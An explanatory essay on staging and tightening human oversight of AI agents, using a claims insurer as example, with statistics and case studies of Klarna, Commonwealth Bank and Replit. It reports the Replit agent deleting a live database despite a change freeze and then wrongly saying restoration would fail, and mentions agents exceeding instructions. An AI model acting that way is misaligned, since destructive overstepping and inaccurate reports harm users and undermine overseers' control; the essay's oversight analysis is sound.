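|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 237 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 315 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 388 | 7,750 |

The same agent has about an 87% chance of making no more than three errors in 388 claims. But the insurer must choose the number of claims beforehand. If it restarts the count after every error and waits for 150 error-free claims in a row, even a bad agent will eventually pass. An agent that gets 3% of claims wrong would take about 3,200 claims on average, or less than four months for an insurer with 10,000 claims a year.

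That insurer can collect 3,000 ordinary claims in about 16 weeks, but it might see only 60 large fires a year. If an error on a payment could cost £390,000, and a review catches 60% of errors and costs £45 on average, including the cost of correct results that adjusters overturn, then review is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 0.02%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 15,600 claims without an error, or 260 years of large fires, so the agent's record on them can't justify letting it pay them alone, however good it is.

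### What a clean record assumes

The bound applies only to claims like those already checked. If 140 of the 150 were for spoiled food and ten were for fires, the upper bound for fires alone is 26%. An insurer should therefore count each type of claim separately. Loosening supervision can also change the claims, because a dishonest trader has more reason to inflate a stock list once no adjuster will read it. A record from when adjusters had to approve every claim may contain few inflated ones.

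If reviewers catch only a share *d* of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises to 3 / (*n* × *d*). For 150 apparently clean claims, the bound is 3.3% if reviewers catch 60% of errors and 20% if they catch 10%. Some errors take months to appear, so the insurer shouldn't count a repair estimate as correct until it has the builder's final invoice.

The record must also come from the same agent that will handle the next claims. A new model version counts as a different agent, even if it is better on average, because it may fail on different claims. The same can be true of an agent with new instructions or tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour can also drift as it stores information from earlier sessions and takes in outside material.

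After an update, the insurer can avoid starting from scratch by running the new version on 3,000 saved claims with known answers and looking closely at every claim where the two versions disagree. But saved files can't show how a customer would have replied to a question the old version never asked, so the new version should still work under full approval for a while.

Several developers reported in 2026 that their agents had exceeded instructions. These reports limit what firms can conclude from a clean record, because an agent that has never met a particular obstacle hasn't shown what it will do to get past it.

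### Loosening in stages

An insurer can give the agent more freedom in stages, and collect the evidence for each stage during the one before.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the insurer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Running in parallel | Decides every claim, but its decisions have no effect | Where the agent and the adjusters differ, and who was right |
| Approval of every claim | Prepares each payment, which waits for an adjuster | The errors that adjusters correct, and the share they catch |
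| Approval of a sample | Pays most claims itself, while a random share wait for an adjuster | The error rate in the random share |
| Audit afterwards | Pays every claim within its limits | A random sample of paid claims, and any complaints |

Running the agent in parallel with the adjusters gives the fairest comparison, because the adjusters decide without seeing the agent's answer. When an adjuster and the agent differ on a question with a correct answer, a second adjuster should settle it without knowing which answer came from the agent. This stage is expensive, since the adjusters still do all their usual work. It also can't reveal mistakes that occur only when the agent acts, such as sending the same payment twice.

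When adjusters must approve the agent's work on every claim, the insurer can test the agent's actions while someone can still stop them. But adjusters who see a finished draft may go along with it, which makes the agent look better than it is. The insurer therefore needs to know how often adjusters catch the agent's errors before it uses results from this stage to justify moving to the next.

Once the insurer reviews only a sample of payments, the agent makes most payments unsupervised. The insurer should choose the sample at random and exclude from the error rate any claims it adds because they look risky. Otherwise, a month with many suspicious claims would make the agent's performance appear to have declined. Audits find errors too late to stop them, so they suit small payments better than refusals. At any stage, the insurer can limit the damage from errors by starting with a small group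 of customers, as One NZ does.

After some events, such as a new model version or a single payment to the wrong account, a firm should move the agent back a stage without waiting for statistics. Bengio and colleagues describe a scheme from Amazon's cloud business in which systems automatically lose autonomy after a security event.

Firms need a numerical trigger for tightening supervision when an agent's accuracy declines gradually. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 200 claims a week, and adjusters review a random 10% of them and catch 60% of the errors in those they review. The insurer restores full approval if adjusters find two or more errors in the 80 claims sampled over four weeks. If the agent's error rate stays at 0.5%, this will happen by chance about once every three years. If the rate jumps to 5%, there is about a 70% chance that the trigger will be met within the first four weeks.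 By then, the agent will have made about 40 errors, most of them outside the sample. An insurer that can't accept 40 errors needs a larger sample or a lower payment limit.

Stopping the agent doesn't correct its past decisions, so adjusters should also reopen the doubtful claims it has decided since the last satisfactory check.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An insurer can measure what share of errors its adjusters catch by planting some itself. The errors they report aren't enough, because the insurer doesn't know how many they missed. It copies real claim files, adds a known mistake to each copy, and mixes the copies into the approval queue. If an adjuster approves one, software stops the payment and records a miss. Airports test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

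Suppose the adjusters find 30 of 50 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 46% to 72%. If they also found 12 real errors in 1,000 claims, the agent probably made about 20, and about eight got through. This calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. A misplaced decimal point is easy to invent and spot, so it makes more sense to plant copies of mistakes the agent has made, such as counting one delivery twice.

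Planted files can also test whether adjusters notice omissions. The insurer could remove the paragraph about the pallets from a draft and see whether the adjuster asks for it. This test works even though there is no correct answer about what the pallets mean. The insurer should also plant a few unusual claims that the agent decided correctly, because an adjuster who rejects every unusual claim would catch every planted error and still cost the insurer money.

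Testing adjusters often with planted errors may change how well they catch errors. If 2% of ordinary claims contain errors and the insurer plants enough more to raise the share to 5%, adjusters find errors more often and probably stay more alert. That is useful while the tests continue, but the insurer can't assume the same catch rate after they stop. The insurer should tell adjusters that it plants errors, and before blaming anyone for a miss, it should check how much time they had to review the claim.

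### How users loosen supervision in practice

People often relax supervision without such measurements. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, a programming agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next pause. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That seems plausible, since someone who approves every action can stop the agent by saying no and rarely needs to interrupt it. The figures don't show whether users who stopped approving each action were watching closely enough.

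The study didn't compare how many errors new and experienced users let through, so it doesn't show that experienced users' trust was justified. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and some users may simply have changed a setting they found annoying. Users who had bad experiences may also have left before their 750th session.

Data from Anthropic's wider customer base are less reassuring. People appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step is harder when there are more steps, but if errors in complex tasks cost more, this is the opposite of what an insurer should want. (Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.)

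Agents can make up for some of this by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Better evidence comes from inside the company, where Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Looser supervision coincided with better results, but improvements in the agent may explain both.

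Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test, and that supervision may change more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### Three reversals

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied heavily on AI for customer service after strong early results. Fortune (2024) reported that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of chats, that conversations took an average of two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Fifteen months later, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

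Klarna then promised customers that they could always speak to a person, and began a small pilot with freelance staff who choose their own hours. The reversal was only partial, since the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, according to the trade site CX Dive. Later in 2025 Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted by CX Dive, said customers had complained that the chatbot gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions.

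Both accounts could be true if most questions are easy. For example, if satisfaction rises by four points on the 90% of questions that are simple and falls by 30 on the difficult 10%, the average still goes up slightly. A drop in repeat inquiries is also ambiguous, since customers who give up don't ask again. Siemiatkowski later wrote that he and other managers listen to recordings of customers, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. This is one way to find problems that don't show up in averages.

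Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a different mistake when it tried to cut 45 customer-service jobs in July 2025. The bank said its voice bot, which sorted incoming calls (iTnews, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*), had reduced call volumes by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed the figure (People Matters, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*). The union told Information Age that calls were increasing, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering some calls.

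*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal and the bank conceded that workloads had risen. The bank apologised, let the staff choose whether to stay, and began reviewing how it makes such decisions. It had misjudged how much work would remain for people, but none of this shows that the bot worked badly.

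Even an accurate count of the calls a bot avoids doesn't show whether staff have less work overall. A bot that removes 2,000 two-minute calls a week saves about 67 hours, but if 20,000 other calls each take 15 seconds longer because customers have to get past the bot, staff lose about 83 hours. An insurer should check that its adjusters' total workload has fallen, and stayed down, before it lets any of them go, because replacing an experienced adjuster might take a year, while an approval gate can be restored in an afternoon.

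The third reversal followed a sudden failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him restoring the data would not work, but he restored it anyway.

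According to SaaStr, the main cause was the agent's direct access to live data, because testing and the live app shared one database. The freeze existed only as an instruction, which Lemkin had repeated eleven times in capital letters. Replit announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. It also gave the agent access to documentation on restoring data. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database. SaaStr doubted that the new planning mode would enforce a freeze.

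Eight days without a deletion were almost no evidence that the agent would never delete anything. Replit's main remedy was to remove the agent's default access to the live data, which didn't require anyone to approve more actions. An insurer can tighten supervision the same way, for example by removing the agent's tool for changing customers' bank details. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, so a firm should test its backups itself.

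### Whether supervision ever gets tighter again

Critics of stepwise loosening can object that in practice supervision only gets looser, because finding few errors in a quarter is treated as a reason to review less, and reviewing less means finding fewer errors. Suppose an agent always gets 2% of 10,000 claims a year wrong, and adjusters catch 60% of the errors in the claims they review. Full review finds 120 errors a year, reviewing a tenth of the claims finds 12, and reviewing a hundredth finds about one. A manager who looks only at the totals will see what looks like a large improvement, although the agent's error rate is still 2%.

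Financial and career incentives both favour keeping supervision loose. Once a firm removes a review gate, the savings go into next year's budget, the adjusters it no longer needs leave, and those who remain lose practice. A manager who restores the gate has to explain a visible cost, while the losses it prevents are hard to see. Bengio and colleagues concede that governance lags behind how firms grant and adjust autonomy.

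The three reversals show that firms can change course, but they offer little reassurance. Klarna acted after quality had fallen, Commonwealth Bank after a union challenge, and Replit after a customer had lost a database. None of the firms reported that a trigger set in advance had worked as planned.

A better reply is that the insurer can make tighter supervision the default. The agent's permission to pay claims without human approval could expire every six months, and adjusters would then approve every payment again unless a named manager renewed the permission with fresh evidence. That evidence should include the error rate in a random sample, adjusted for the share of errors that reviewers catch, rather than the total number of errors found. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings should check the evidence. The pressure to loosen supervision would remain, since a manager could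 renew the permission as carelessly as an adjuster approves a payment, but the loosening would continue only if someone acted.

The insurer also needs enough people to carry out the decision. At 200 claims a week and half an hour each, full approval takes 100 hours a week, or nearly three full-time adjusters, while a 10% sample takes ten hours. An insurer that has kept one adjuster can't restore full approval immediately without creating a backlog. It could arrange beforehand to borrow trained staff from another department, or restore approval first for the claims where an error would cost most and accept that the rest will wait.
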